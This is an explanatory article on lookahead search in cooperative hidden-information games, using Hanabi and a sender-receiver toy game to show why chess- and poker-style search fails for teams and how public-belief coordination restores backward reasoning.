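# Search in cooperative games with hidden information: why chess-style lookahead fails for teams and how belief-based search works

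## Hanabi, hidden cards and what a player can believe

A program using lookahead search improves its decisions during play by simulating what could follow from each option and choosing the one with the best outcome. This has been very successful in competitive games such as chess, Go and poker. It is harder to use in cooperative games with hidden information, where teammates share one score but see different things. A move in these games both changes the position and gives teammates information, so its value depends partly on how they interpret it. Much of the research on this problem uses a single card game, Hanabi.

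### Lookahead in chess and Go

A chess program looks ahead by trying moves from the current position, then the replies to those moves, and so on until it reaches positions whose value it can estimate. It then works backwards, assuming each side picks its best option. A ply is one move by one player, so a two-ply search considers a move and the reply to it.

Go programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the tree of future positions selectively. For each move in the tree, the program records how often it has tried the move and keeps updating an estimate of the move's value. It then mostly simulates moves that look good or that it has hardly tried. A policy, meaning a rule that gives a player's action (or a probability for each action) in every situation, guides which moves it tries first. Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021) report in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning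 Fine-Tuning* that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, plays below top human level without search, and that they knew of no superhuman Go program that did not use some form of tree search.

Fickinger and colleagues call these methods tabular. A tabular search stores a separate value or choice for each situation it reaches and doesn't reuse results from one situation in similar ones. This is tolerable in chess, where a good program can ignore nearly all continuations. Hidden cards and random draws create many more situations to distinguish, and a program can safely ignore far fewer of them.

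### The rules of Hanabi

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed Hanabi as a test for AI and described it as a kind of team solitaire. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so only their partner can see them.

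On each turn a player does one of three things:

- **Hint.** The player spends one of the team's eight hint tokens, names a colour or a rank, and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches.
- **Discard.** The player puts a card face up out of the game and recovers a token. The rules forbid this while the team has all eight.
- **Play.** The player puts a card on the table. If it is the next card of its colour it joins the stack. Otherwise it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives.

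A player who plays or discards draws a replacement. Finishing a stack returns one token. When someone draws the last card, each player has one more turn.

The score is the number of cards on the stacks, so the maximum is 25. Under Antoine Bauza's rules for *Hanabi*, a team that loses its third life loses the game. Researchers now usually record such a game as 0 points, however many cards were on the stacks.

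A team that reaches the perfect score of 25 can give at most 29 hints. It starts with eight hint tokens, can recover up to 17 by discarding, and gets four usable ones from finished stacks. It has 25 cards to play, and identifying a card by hints alone usually takes one hint for colour and one for rank. A single hint can cover several cards, but Bard and colleagues conclude that the literal content of the hints still cannot identify everything the team needs to play, so players have to get more information out of each action.

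### What an action can mean

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two levels of meaning in a hint. The first is its literal content, such as "your second card is red", which would be just as informative from a partner who picked hints at random. The second comes from the partner's choice of this hint over the alternatives. Suppose a player's only red card is a red 1 and the red stack is empty. The hint "red" doesn't reveal the card's rank, but the player can ask why the partner would use a hint token on it now and conclude that it must be playable. Bard and colleagues observe that even beginners reason this way in their first game.

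A convention is a shared way of reading actions that the rules do not impose. The H-Group, a community of online players that started in 2016, agrees before the game begins on conventions for hints, plays and discards. In the H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, a hint that touches a player's oldest unhinted card can mean "keep this", while most other hints mean that one particular card is playable now. After an opening hint about 1s, there is an agreed order for playing them, and a player who skips one is warning the next player not to discard their oldest unhinted card. Late in the game, a player can discard from the second position for no visible reason to signal, without using a hint token, that the partner has a playable card in the second position.

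*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) provides some evidence of how much people rely on such readings. It examines 9,017 plays by people in 425 two-player games and computes the chance that each would fail, given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. The average was 31.4%, but the players failed 5.3% of the time. If the players had no side channel such as chat, the difference implies that their partners' choices depended on the hidden cards in ways that the literal content does not capture. It doesn't show that agreed conventions were responsible, because a partner who prefers to hint playable cards would also produce a gap. The games came from a website whose community publishes a convention system, so casual players may well rely less on such readings.

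### Histories, policies and the blueprint

The standard model for a team of this kind is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each time *t* the world is in a state *s*, which in Hanabi includes both hands and the order of the deck. Player *i* receives an observation *oᵢ* that reveals only part of the state, and takes an action *aᵢ*. The actions, sometimes together with chance, determine the next state and a reward *r* that the whole team shares.

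Player *i*'s action-observation history, *τᵢ*, is everything that player has seen and done so far. The player's choice can depend only on this history, so a policy *πᵢ* is a function from histories to actions or action probabilities. The team wants the combination of policies with the highest expected total reward. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) notes that finding this combination is NEXP-hard in general. No efficient method can therefore find it for every such game.

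Search programs therefore start from a decent policy for the whole team, called a blueprint (π_b), which is fixed before play and known to every member. Search then tries to improve it. Programmers can write a blueprint by hand as a set of rules or train one by reinforcement learning. The H-Group's documents serve a similar purpose for human players, but they leave much of the endgame to context and common sense, while a blueprint must give an action for every history that could arise.

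### One belief update by hand

A player who cannot see her own cards can still assign probabilities to them. Her private belief is her probability distribution over the hidden facts, given her own history and the policies that she assumes the others follow. (A public belief, by contrast, uses only what everyone has seen.)

A player's beliefs about their own cards start with card counting. In an example from Fukushima and colleagues, hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to ranks 2 to 5. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack is at 3. After the player subtracts every copy they can see, eight possible cards remain: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5. Only the red 2 and the blue 4s are playable, so playing the card would succeed with probability 3/8.

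The partner's behaviour can then shift these numbers. In a simpler case, Ann has one unknown card, which is of kind A, B or C. Three copies of A, two of B and one of C are hidden from her, so before her partner Ben moves, she gives the three kinds probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Under the blueprint, Ben would give a hint if Ann's card were A and discard if it were B or C. Ben then discards.

Bayes' rule says how Ann should respond. For each kind *k*, she multiplies her old belief *B(k)* by the probability that the blueprint assigns to Ben's action *a* if her card is *k*, and then rescales so that the results sum to one:

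new *B(k)* = π_b(*a* | *k*) · *B(k)* / Σⱼ π_b(*a* | *j*) · *B(j)*

| Kind | Unseen copies | Belief before | Chance of a discard under the blueprint | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| C | 1 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The products sum to 1/2, and dividing each by 1/2 gives the last column. If A was the only playable kind, Ann's chance of a successful play has fallen from one half to zero, although no hint has touched the card.

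A program does the same for whole hands. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learned Belief Search* that it would generally also need beliefs about what the other players have observed, since their actions depend on their own histories. This is unnecessary in two-player Hanabi, because once Ann supposes a particular hand for herself, she knows everything Ben has seen and can look up what the blueprint would have had him do. Facebook AI (2019) counts at most about 10 million hands to check, which is manageable for a computer.

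Ann can use her belief to estimate the value of an action by rollouts, which are simulated continuations of the game from a sampled hidden state. For each rollout, she samples a hand according to her belief, simulates the action and has both players follow the blueprint to the end of the game. She then averages the scores over many rollouts. Comparing her possible next actions in this way is a one-ply search. It cannot find a joint deviation, which is a change of plan that helps only if Ben changes his play as well.

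All of this is valid only if Ben follows the blueprint. Suppose he takes the blueprint's action nine times in ten and otherwise does the opposite, discarding where he should hint and hinting where he should discard. The middle column then reads 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and Ann's belief after the discard should be 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Kind A is still possible, but Ann wrongly excludes it if she trusts the blueprint completely. The problem is worse if Ben does something that the blueprint would not do for any hand Ann could hold, because every product is then zero and the formula gives no answer. Bard and colleagues describe this happening to SmartBot, a rule-based program that assumes its partners share its rules. With other partners, it can conclude that one of its cards has no possible value.

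Lerer and colleagues measured how much such errors can lower a team's score. They had two players search independently, each wrongly assuming that the other was following the blueprint, SmartBot's rules. They had to build in some doubt about the partner to keep the players' beliefs from becoming empty. Even so, when the players left the blueprint for any estimated gain, the team averaged about 14 points, against 22.99 for the blueprint without search. Requiring an estimated gain of at least 0.2 points before each departure raised the average to 24.18 in the best setting, presumably because the players then misled each other less often.

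### How to read Hanabi scores

Most published scores come from self-play, in which a program partners with a copy of itself. The best two-player averages lie between 24 and 25 points, where small differences are easy to underrate. In experiments by Lerer and colleagues, a form of search that used more computation raised the average only from 24.53 to 24.61 points, but it raised the share of perfect games from 71.1% to 75.5%.

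The average shortfall from 25 equals the share of imperfect games multiplied by the average number of points lost in an imperfect game. Both of these programs lose about 1.6 points per imperfect game, so each extra 0.01 points in the average score corresponds to roughly 0.6 percentage points more perfect games.

However, the sampling noise is about the same size. Fickinger and colleagues played 2,000 games with each of four search methods and got averages from 24.57 to 24.62, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03. The highest average was still the two-player record when *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) surveyed the field, but these games alone are hardly enough to distinguish it from the other three. Fickinger and colleagues acknowledge this, and they added a harder variant, with two hint tokens instead of eight, to make the differences between the methods larger.

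The highest achievable average is also somewhat below 25, because some shuffles make a perfect score impossible, but nobody knows its exact value. Foerster and colleagues give 24.9 as the best known result for two players who cheat by looking at their own cards, so a team averaging 24.61 has perhaps 0.3 points left to gain.

Averages and perfect-game rates can rank programs differently. Bard and colleagues report that in two-player games SmartBot averaged 22.99 points and had 29.6% perfect games, while FireFlower, whose programmer aimed at winning outright, averaged 22.56 points and had 52.6%. Games that end at 0 weigh heavily on an average, since replacing one perfect game in a hundred with a 0 lowers it by 0.25 points.

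For the same reason, it matters how a study scores lost games. In Fukushima and colleagues' data, teams of one person and one program averaged 7.2 points and teams of two programs averaged 10.7 when a lost game counted as 0. When lost games kept the points already on the table, the averages were 12.1 and 11.7, so the mixed teams no longer trailed. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this more lenient scoring for general language models such as OpenAI's o3, the best of which averaged about 15 to 18 points. Those averages would be lower, by an unknown amount, if lost games counted as 0, as they do in the search papers.

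Comparisons with people are even less exact. Lerer and colleagues found no reliable statistics for top human players, but experienced players told them that the best pairs might get a perfect score in 60% to 70% of two-player games when they aim for one. Facebook AI also relied on the judgement of experienced players who had evaluated its program when it announced that the program had passed elite human performance.

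## Why lookahead from chess and poker breaks down in a team

Searching one ply ahead is manageable as long as the partner keeps to the blueprint. Chess and poker methods run into four separate difficulties when used to plan several moves ahead for a whole team, and a two-move game is enough to show all four.

A sender sees a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then sends the receiver a message, which is also 0 or 1. The receiver, who sees only the message, either guesses the bit or passes. A correct guess earns the team 10 points, a wrong guess earns 0, and passing earns 6. The team always gets 10 if the sender sends the bit and the receiver guesses whatever the message was. It also always gets 10 if the sender sends the opposite of the bit and the receiver guesses the opposite of the message.

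### Searching as if the hidden cards were known

The simplest way to use chess-style search in a card game is determinisation. The program deals the hidden cards at random, consistent with what it knows, and solves the game as if every card lay face up. It repeats this for many deals and picks the action with the best average result. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (Goodman, 2019) mentions bridge and Klondike solitaire as games where programs have used this method.

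This lookahead fails in the sender-receiver game because the simulated receiver can see the bit and always guesses correctly. Both messages therefore score 10 points, and the search gives no advantage to messages that encode the bit over arbitrary ones. If the sender may also stay silent, and sending any message loses one point, the search scores silence at 10 and a message at 9, so the sender stays silent. The real receiver learns nothing and passes for 6 points, although honest messages would have earned 9.

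The underlying error, strategy fusion, is that the simulated receiver guesses 0 in some deals and 1 in others, although a real receiver could not tell those deals apart. Extended versions of the method are meant to reduce this error. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) delays turning the cards face up in the search and reports clear gains in games where strategy fusion matters most. The delay reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because information still loses its value in the simulation once the cards are face up.

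Information-set Monte Carlo tree search grows one tree in which each node stands for all the states a player cannot tell apart, and it draws a new deal for each pass through the tree. The searching player therefore has to choose one action for all the deals that look the same to them, but their simulated teammates do not. In Goodman's example, Ann is searching, and Ben holds a playable red 2 that she can see and he cannot. Each new deal changes only Ann's hand, because she already knows Ben's, so playing the red 2 succeeds whenever the simulation reaches Ben's turn, whatever Ann did before. In the simulation, a hint about that card uses up a token without making Ben's play any more likely to succeed.

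Goodman argues that this leak is unusually harmful in Hanabi. In most card games, players have private knowledge of their own cards, so the leak can affect the simulation only after the searching player's next move, deep in the tree. In Hanabi, Ann has private knowledge of Ben's hand, so the leak corrupts the very next move.

Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues (2017) measured the effect in *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents*. They placed one program at a time in teams of two to five with seven kinds of partner, one of which moved at random. With one second per move, information-set search averaged 5.9 points, against 4.59 for random legal moves. When the search could use copies of its partners' programs to predict their moves, it averaged 10.74. The best set of hand-written rules, which did no searching, still averaged more, at 11.18. The predicting version scored highest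 in games of three to five players, but its poor results in two-player games brought its overall average below that of the rules.

Goodman tried to fix the search without assuming that the partners' programs are known. When the simulation reaches Ben's turn, the program deals him a new hand that fits what *he* knows. He may now play an unplayable card and lose a life, so a hint that prevents this gains value. The table gives average scores for four-player games with three seconds per move. Lost games keep their points. "Rules" in the second column means a simple rule-based player finishes each simulated game.

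| Actions considered in the tree | Rollouts | Ordinary information-set search | With new hands dealt at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to 32 | Random | 3.94 | 5.21 |
| All, up to 32 | Rules | 18.36 | 18.48 |
| At most 9, chosen by rules | Random | 10.67 | 18.14 |
| At most 9, chosen by rules | Rules | 8.97 | 19.84 |

The repair made little difference until Goodman also reduced the number of actions. With up to 32 actions at each turn, the tree barely reached past the next few players, so the search had little chance of finding a hint's benefits. The rule-based player used in the rollouts scores 17.20 on its own in under a millisecond per move, so the rules account for much of the score in the second row. Adding a single convention, that a hint touching one card of the next player means "play this", raised the best score from 19.84 to 20.81.

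The repair also has a flaw. Ben's simulated hand may contain a yellow 5 where Ann can see a red 2. If he plays it, the rest of the simulation follows a game that Ann knows is impossible, yet the result still counts towards the average for her action. Goodman suspects that this is why some scores fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points when the program had ten seconds instead of one, but the standard errors were 0.2 to 0.3, so the falls may well be due to chance. More importantly, the program treats every deal that fits the literal hints as equally likely. It makes no use of a partner's choice of one hint over another, except where Goodman wrote in a convention by hand.

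### A position has no value of its own

A chess program can find the best move in a late position and work backwards, because the value of the position doesn't depend on how the players reached it. In the sender-receiver game, the receiver moves last, so working backwards would start with the receiver's move. But the right response to a message of 1 depends on what the sender would have sent if the bit had been 0.

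To see how much it depends on this, suppose the sender always sends 1 when the bit is 1, and sends 1 with probability *p* when the bit is 0. Bayes' rule gives

P(bit is 1 | message is 1) = ½ / (½ + ½*p*) = 1 / (1 + *p*).

Guessing 1 is then worth 10/(1 + *p*) points on average, which beats the 6 points for passing when *p* is below 2/3. If *p* is 0, the receiver should guess and expects 10 points, but if *p* is 1, the message carries no information and the receiver should pass. The bit and the message can be the same in both cases, so the best choice differs only because of what the sender would have done if the bit had been different.

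Goodman gives an example of this from whist, where players rarely lead a low card from a suit in which they hold the ace. A low heart therefore suggests that the leader doesn't have the ace of hearts, but only because the leader would probably have played differently with it. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) makes the general point that, with hidden information, the value of a part of the game tree depends on the strategy played above it as well as inside it. For teams, *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues, 2021) concludes that dynamic programming, the general form of this backward reasoning, does not apply directly to the individual players.

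Poker has the same problem. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos) demonstrates it with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double from one point to two if either player chooses scissors. The best strategy is to play rock and paper with probability 40% each and scissors with probability 20%. Against an opponent who does this, all three moves are worth 0 on average. A search that looks one move ahead and uses these values finds three equal options, so it cannot recover the 40-40-20 mixture. It might choose rock every time, and an opponent who noticed would switch to paper.

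One solution in poker is to let the simulated opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game where the search stops. The opponent must make the same choice in all situations it cannot tell apart. A program that used this method with fewer than ten strategies beat two earlier top poker programs while running on a four-core processor.

A team can't simply copy the poker method of letting the other player choose among several continuations. If a poker program gives its opponent too many good options, the worst result is that it plays too cautiously. If Ann's program assumes her teammate Ben will choose the continuation that best suits her move, her estimate is right only when Ben actually chooses it, and he can't know which one she had in mind.

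Hu and colleagues point out that a player also needs beliefs about what teammates have seen. A variant of the sender-receiver game shows why knowing the state of the world is not enough.

Suppose messages in the sender-receiver game get lost half the time and the sender doesn't find out. A receiver who gets the message guesses correctly, which earns the team 10 points, and one who gets nothing passes, which earns 6. The sender can repeat the message with certain delivery, but this takes one point off the team's score. Without the repeat, the team expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8 points, and with it the team gets 10 − 1 = 9. If the sender knew that the first message had arrived, repeating it would only lose a point. The bit is the same whether or not the message arrived, so the sender needs a belief about the receiver's history as well as knowledge of the bit.

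### Improving one player at a time

A team can avoid these difficulties by improving one player's policy while holding everyone else's fixed. That player then faces an ordinary problem with one decision-maker. The team could repeat this for each player in turn until nobody can improve further.

This can stop at a poor policy. Suppose the sender always sends 0 and the receiver always passes, so that the team gets 6 points. There are two natural changes to consider:

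| | Receiver always passes | Receiver guesses the message |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender always sends 0** | 6 | 5 |
| **Sender sends the bit** | 6 | 10 |

The sender gains nothing by changing alone, because the receiver ignores the message. The receiver loses by changing alone, because guessing 0 every time is right only half the time. If both change, they get 10, but Fickinger and colleagues observe that a search cannot find this kind of joint deviation if it assumes the partner will follow the blueprint on all later turns.

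Sokota and colleagues describe the general version of this procedure, alternating maximisation. It always reaches a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies that no player can improve by changing alone, but the result can be arbitrarily far from the best the team could do. For example, in a larger sender-receiver game, the secret is one of 100 numbers, the sender can send any of them, and a correct guess earns 500 points. A receiver who guesses without help gets 5 points on average, so passing for 6 still looks better, even though the players could get 500 together.

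In the original game, the sender loses nothing by starting to send the bit, so it might do so by chance, perhaps through a random tie-break, which would give the receiver a reason to change too. A small penalty for sending a 1 removes this possibility. If the penalty is 0.1 points, a sender who changes alone lowers the team's average from 6 to 5.95, although changing together would still give 9.95. Each hint in Hanabi uses up a token, so a new use for a hint can easily hurt the team until the partner understands it. A program that leaves the blueprint only for a minimum estimated gain, as in the experiments of Lerer and colleagues, would not change even in the original game, because the sender gains nothing by changing alone.

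Some evidence suggests that ordinary learning programs have this kind of trouble in practice. Sokota and colleagues tested five multi-agent learning methods on six tiny games, each small enough to solve exactly. After tuning, the methods solved between one and four of the games. A standard learning method solved all six when it chose the whole team's rules from public information, as an imaginary coordinator would. The comparison doesn't separate getting stuck from other causes of poor learning, but the games are too small for size to be the explanation.

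Even when players can change their strategies together, they have to make the *same* change. The sender-receiver game has two perfect codes, and a sender using one with a receiver using the other gets 0 points, which is worse than never communicating. Two-player zero-sum games such as heads-up poker don't have this problem because, as Brown and colleagues note, any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes a similar point about planning for a team as if one player chose everyone's actions. This gives the right optimal value, but it doesn't determine which of several optimal combinations each player will choose when acting independently.

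### Too many rules to list

A search could find joint deviations by checking every combination of rules. This is easy in the sender-receiver game. The sender chooses one of two messages for each of two bit values, so it has 2² = 4 possible rules. The receiver chooses one of three actions for each of two messages, so it has 3² = 9. Two of the 4 × 9 = 36 combinations score 10.

A prescription is a rule that assigns an action to each private situation a player might be in. A player with *A* actions and *n* possible private situations has *Aⁿ* possible prescriptions. With 20 actions and only ten private situations, one player has about 10¹³. The team's total is the product of the players' totals.

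A Hanabi player has about 20 actions, so a one-step search compares about 20 options. Fickinger and colleagues put the number of two-step joint policies at 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶. The simplest way to get this number is to count the possible rules for the partner's reply, each of which assigns one of about 20 replies to each of about 20 first moves.

A chess program with 20 moves and 20 replies to each would need to look at only 400 pairs, since it can choose the best reply to each move separately. A team can't choose its replies separately, because whether playing the second card is a good answer to a hint depends on which hands would have led the partner to give that hint instead of another.

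The figure is only a rough indication because it leaves out the replying player's private information. A rule that distinguished a million possible hands would have an exponent a million times larger. Fickinger and colleagues also give a formula that multiplies each player's number of private situations by their number of actions, then multiplies the results across players. For two players with 10 million situations and 20 actions each, the formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁶, far below 20²⁰. Either number is too large for a search that treats every case separately, so they train a neural network during play instead.

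### What NEXP-completeness means

There is a limit to how much a cleverer algorithm, which might avoid listing all the rules, can help. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) study the problem of deciding whether a team has a policy whose expected score reaches a given target over a given number of steps in a Dec-POMDP. They prove that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more players, provided that the number of steps is smaller than the number of states.

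NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, which can grow like 2 raised to a power of the problem's size. "Complete" means that the question is in this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP are different, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the general problem. This conclusion doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP. Bernstein and colleagues add that any exact algorithm most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

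With one decision-maker, the same question is much easier. An algorithm can answer it in polynomial time if the player sees the whole state. If part of the state is hidden, the question is PSPACE-complete, and known exact methods take exponential time. A single player can summarise their history in one belief and plan from it, but teammates with different histories have different beliefs, and none knows exactly what the others believe.

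The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game for two players. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of given types can fill a large square grid so that neighbouring tiles always match. In the game, each player sees one of two randomly chosen squares and names a tile for it, without knowing the other's. The team loses a point if the squares are the same and the tiles differ, if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't match, or if a player names the wrong tile for the top left corner.

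A team that never loses a point must therefore have agreed on a correct tiling of the entire grid beforehand. This plan can be very large even when the game is short. On a grid 1,024 squares wide, 40 coin flips are enough to choose the two squares, but each player's rule has to cover more than a million squares.

Finding a nearly optimal policy is also NEXP-complete in general, as Sokota and colleagues note. Restricting the kind of game can make the problem much easier. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identify classes of team problems whose difficulty ranges from NEXP down to P. One such restriction is that a player's actions do not affect another player's part of the world. They also give two algorithms that solve useful classes of goal-directed problems in polynomial time. Letting the players communicate doesn't change the worst-case difficulty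 of any class they study.

These results are about families of problems of growing size. Hanabi with 50 cards is a single game, so the theorem does not limit how well a program can play it.

### Why poker is easier to search

Poker programs have dealt successfully with hidden information, and Bard and colleagues describe Hanabi as closer to poker than to chess in this respect. But Hanabi has far more hidden information. A Texas hold'em player has two private cards from a deck of 52, so there are 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 possible private hands. In two-player Hanabi, a player's private information is the partner's hand. Five positions and 25 kinds of card give 25⁵ = 9,765,625 arrangements, the source of the earlier figure of about 10 million, though the deck has too few copies of some cards to make a few of these. That is over 7,000 times as many as in poker, but the number is usually smaller once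 the players have exchanged some hints.

Poker has few enough possible hands that a program can work with all of them at once. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) explains this with a game in which two players each hold one of 52 cards and have three actions. It describes the situation with 104 probabilities, one for each card that each player could hold, and a move with 156 probabilities, one for each action with each card. The same description of the situation takes 2 × 1,326 = 2,652 probabilities for the private hands in Texas hold'em, but close to 20 million in the worst case in Hanabi.

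The search methods behind superhuman poker solve part of the game during play, and that part grows quickly with the amount of private information. *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (Sokota, Farina and colleagues, 2023) identifies this as a general weakness of these methods. The private cards in Texas hold'em also stay the same for the whole hand, whereas Hanabi players keep drawing new ones.

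Poker and Hanabi differ in players' incentives to share information as well as in size. A heads-up poker player has no partner to inform and usually wants to reveal as little as possible. Hanabi players want to reveal as much as they can, but Bard and colleagues emphasise that the players have no separate channel for doing so.

### How often benchmarks require this reasoning

Team games can demand all of this, but the ones researchers often use to test cooperative learning programs may demand much less. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined 37 commonly used scenarios, including simple navigation tasks, simulated combat, robot control, the kitchen game Overcooked and Hanabi. They trained programs with and without memory by two standard methods, using ten random seeds for each. They checked whether memory improved the results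 and whether the programs' actions depended on the history.

Actions depended on the history in all 37 scenarios, but memory brought a statistically significant improvement in only 16 (43.2%). Five of the remaining scenarios come from the original version of Overcooked, where players can see everything and memory helps little. Without those five, memory brought a significant improvement in exactly half of the scenarios. In 26 of the 37 scenarios, one player's private information helped predict another player's actions beyond what the other player's own history explained. Only the three navigation tasks passed all of the tests as a group.

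A high score on many of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a program can reason about hidden information and teammates. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that the games themselves may still pose such problems, because all the measurements depend on the policies that the two training methods found. With ten seeds, the experiments could also have missed a modest benefit.

In Hanabi, memory raised the average return by 0.28, which was not significant. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to training methods that failed to make good use of memory. But Lerer and colleagues improved every Hanabi program they tested by adding a search that computes beliefs from the partner's past actions. Some of that improvement comes from looking ahead, but it also suggests that the history contains useful information that the simpler programs never learned to use.

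## The imaginary coordinator: turning a team into one decision-maker

Lookahead is hard for a team because its members make decisions using different information. Control engineers have the same problem when several controllers run one system from different sensor readings. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) showed how to restate such a problem as one with a single decision-maker, without giving any player extra information.

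### What the coordinator does

The single decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who knows only what all the players know. In Hanabi, the coordinator sees the stacks, the discards, the hints and every past action, but nobody's hand. Since it can't choose a sensible hint without seeing the hands, it issues a prescription, which is a rule such as "if your partner's newest card is playable, hint red, and otherwise discard". The player whose turn it is looks at the partner's hand and applies the rule.

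Every player can run a copy of the coordinator, because its choices depend only on public information. Sokota and colleagues point out that identical copies with the same public inputs produce the same prescriptions, as if one coordinator were in charge. No player has to take that role, and the players send each other nothing beyond their ordinary moves.

Nayyar and colleagues prove that the coordinator can achieve exactly what the team can. If the players have a policy that depends on public and private information, fixing the public information leaves a rule that maps private information to actions. That rule is a prescription, so the coordinator can reproduce the policy. Conversely, players who know the coordinator's strategy can work out its current prescription from the public record and apply it to their private information. The proof requires that public information never disappears,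 because the players must be able to reconstruct all earlier prescriptions.

A small example from Nayyar and colleagues shows how the coordinator reduces the number of comparisons. Two players see a public signal, and each also sees a private one. Each signal has two possible values, and each player chooses between two actions. A player's policy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of public and private signals, so there are 2⁴ = 16 policies per player and 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator can solve a separate problem for each value of the public signal. In each problem, a player has 2² = 4 possible prescriptions, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs to compare, or 32 across both problems.

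Earlier researchers had used versions of this idea for particular patterns of sharing. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) lists several of these patterns, including controllers learning each other's data after a delay or at regular intervals. Nayyar and colleagues' model covers any fixed arrangement in which the players keep adding some of their private data to a shared record.

### The public belief

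The coordinator doesn't know the players' private information, but it can assign probabilities to it. The public belief *b* is the probability distribution over all the players' private information, given only what everyone has seen and the prescriptions used so far. If the game has other hidden facts that matter, *b* covers those too.

The team's problem now has the form of an ordinary decision process with one decision-maker, which Foerster and colleagues call the public belief Markov decision process. In a game where players take turns, one step goes as follows:

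1. The coordinator starts with the public belief *b* and chooses a prescription Γ for the player whose turn it is.
2. That player, whose private information is *x*, takes the action *a* = Γ(*x*).
3. Everyone sees *a*, and the coordinator rules out every private situation in which Γ would have led to a different action. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one.
4. The coordinator updates the belief for anything else that happens, such as a new card, and the next step begins.

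Step 3 is Bayes' rule with a prescription in place of the blueprint:

new *b*(*x*) = *b*(*x*) · 1[Γ(*x*) = *a*] / Σ_y *b*(*y*) · 1[Γ(*y*) = *a*]

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The new belief depends on the whole prescription, including the actions it assigns to hands that the player doesn't hold. If the rule is "always discard", a discard reveals nothing about the hand, but under the rule in the Hanabi example it shows that the partner's newest card isn't playable.

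Backward reasoning works again, because the value of a public belief doesn't depend on how the team reached it. If *R*(*b*, Γ) is the expected immediate reward and *b′* is the belief after a public observation *o*, the value of *b* is

*V*(*b*) = max over Γ of [ *R*(*b*, Γ) + Σₒ P(*o* | *b*, Γ) · *V*(*b′*) ]

Nayyar and colleagues show that the team has an optimal policy in which each player uses only their private information and the public belief, so the players can forget the rest of the public history. They add that this cannot be proved by improving one player's policy at a time. If a teammate's policy still uses the full public history, a player may also need that history to predict what the teammate will do.

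### Solving the sender-receiver game

In the sender-receiver game, the sender reports a random bit with a message of 0 or 1, and the receiver either tries to guess the bit for 10 points or passes for 6. Let *p* now stand for the public probability that the bit is 1.

The last stage comes first. The receiver has no private information, so a prescription for the receiver is just an action. Guessing 1 is worth 10*p* on average, guessing 0 is worth 10(1 − *p*), and passing is worth 6. The value of the last stage is therefore

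*V*(*p*) = max(10*p*, 10(1 − *p*), 6)

The receiver should guess 1 if *p* is above 0.6, guess 0 if *p* is below 0.4, and pass in between. Given *p*, the receiver needs no assumption about the sender, because *p* already accounts for everything about the sender's rule that is relevant to this choice.

The coordinator can then compare the sender's four prescriptions, starting from *p* = 1/2:

| Sender's prescription | *p* after the message | Value |
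|---|---|---|
| Send the bit | 0 or 1 | 10 |
| Send the opposite of the bit | 1 or 0 | 10 |
| Always send 0 | 1/2 | 6 |
| Always send 1 | 1/2 | 6 |

The same calculation works for a partly informative rule. Suppose the sender always sends 1 when the bit is 1 and tosses a coin to choose the message when the bit is 0. Three quarters of the messages are then 1s, which leave *p* at 2/3 and are worth 6.67 points. The other quarter are 0s, which leave *p* at 0 and are worth 10. The average is 7.5 points.

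The coordinator also avoids the trap in which the sender always sends 0 and the receiver always passes. When it considers "send the bit", the resulting values of *p* are 0 and 1, and *V* already includes the receiver's best response to each, so the coordinator evaluates both players' changes as one decision. It still avoids the trap if sending a 1 carries a penalty of 0.1 points, because sending the bit is still worth 9.95.

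The two perfect codes remain tied, so all copies of the coordinator must break ties in the same way. This is easy to ensure when one programmer supplies every player's program, but we would have to assume that any other teammate does the same.

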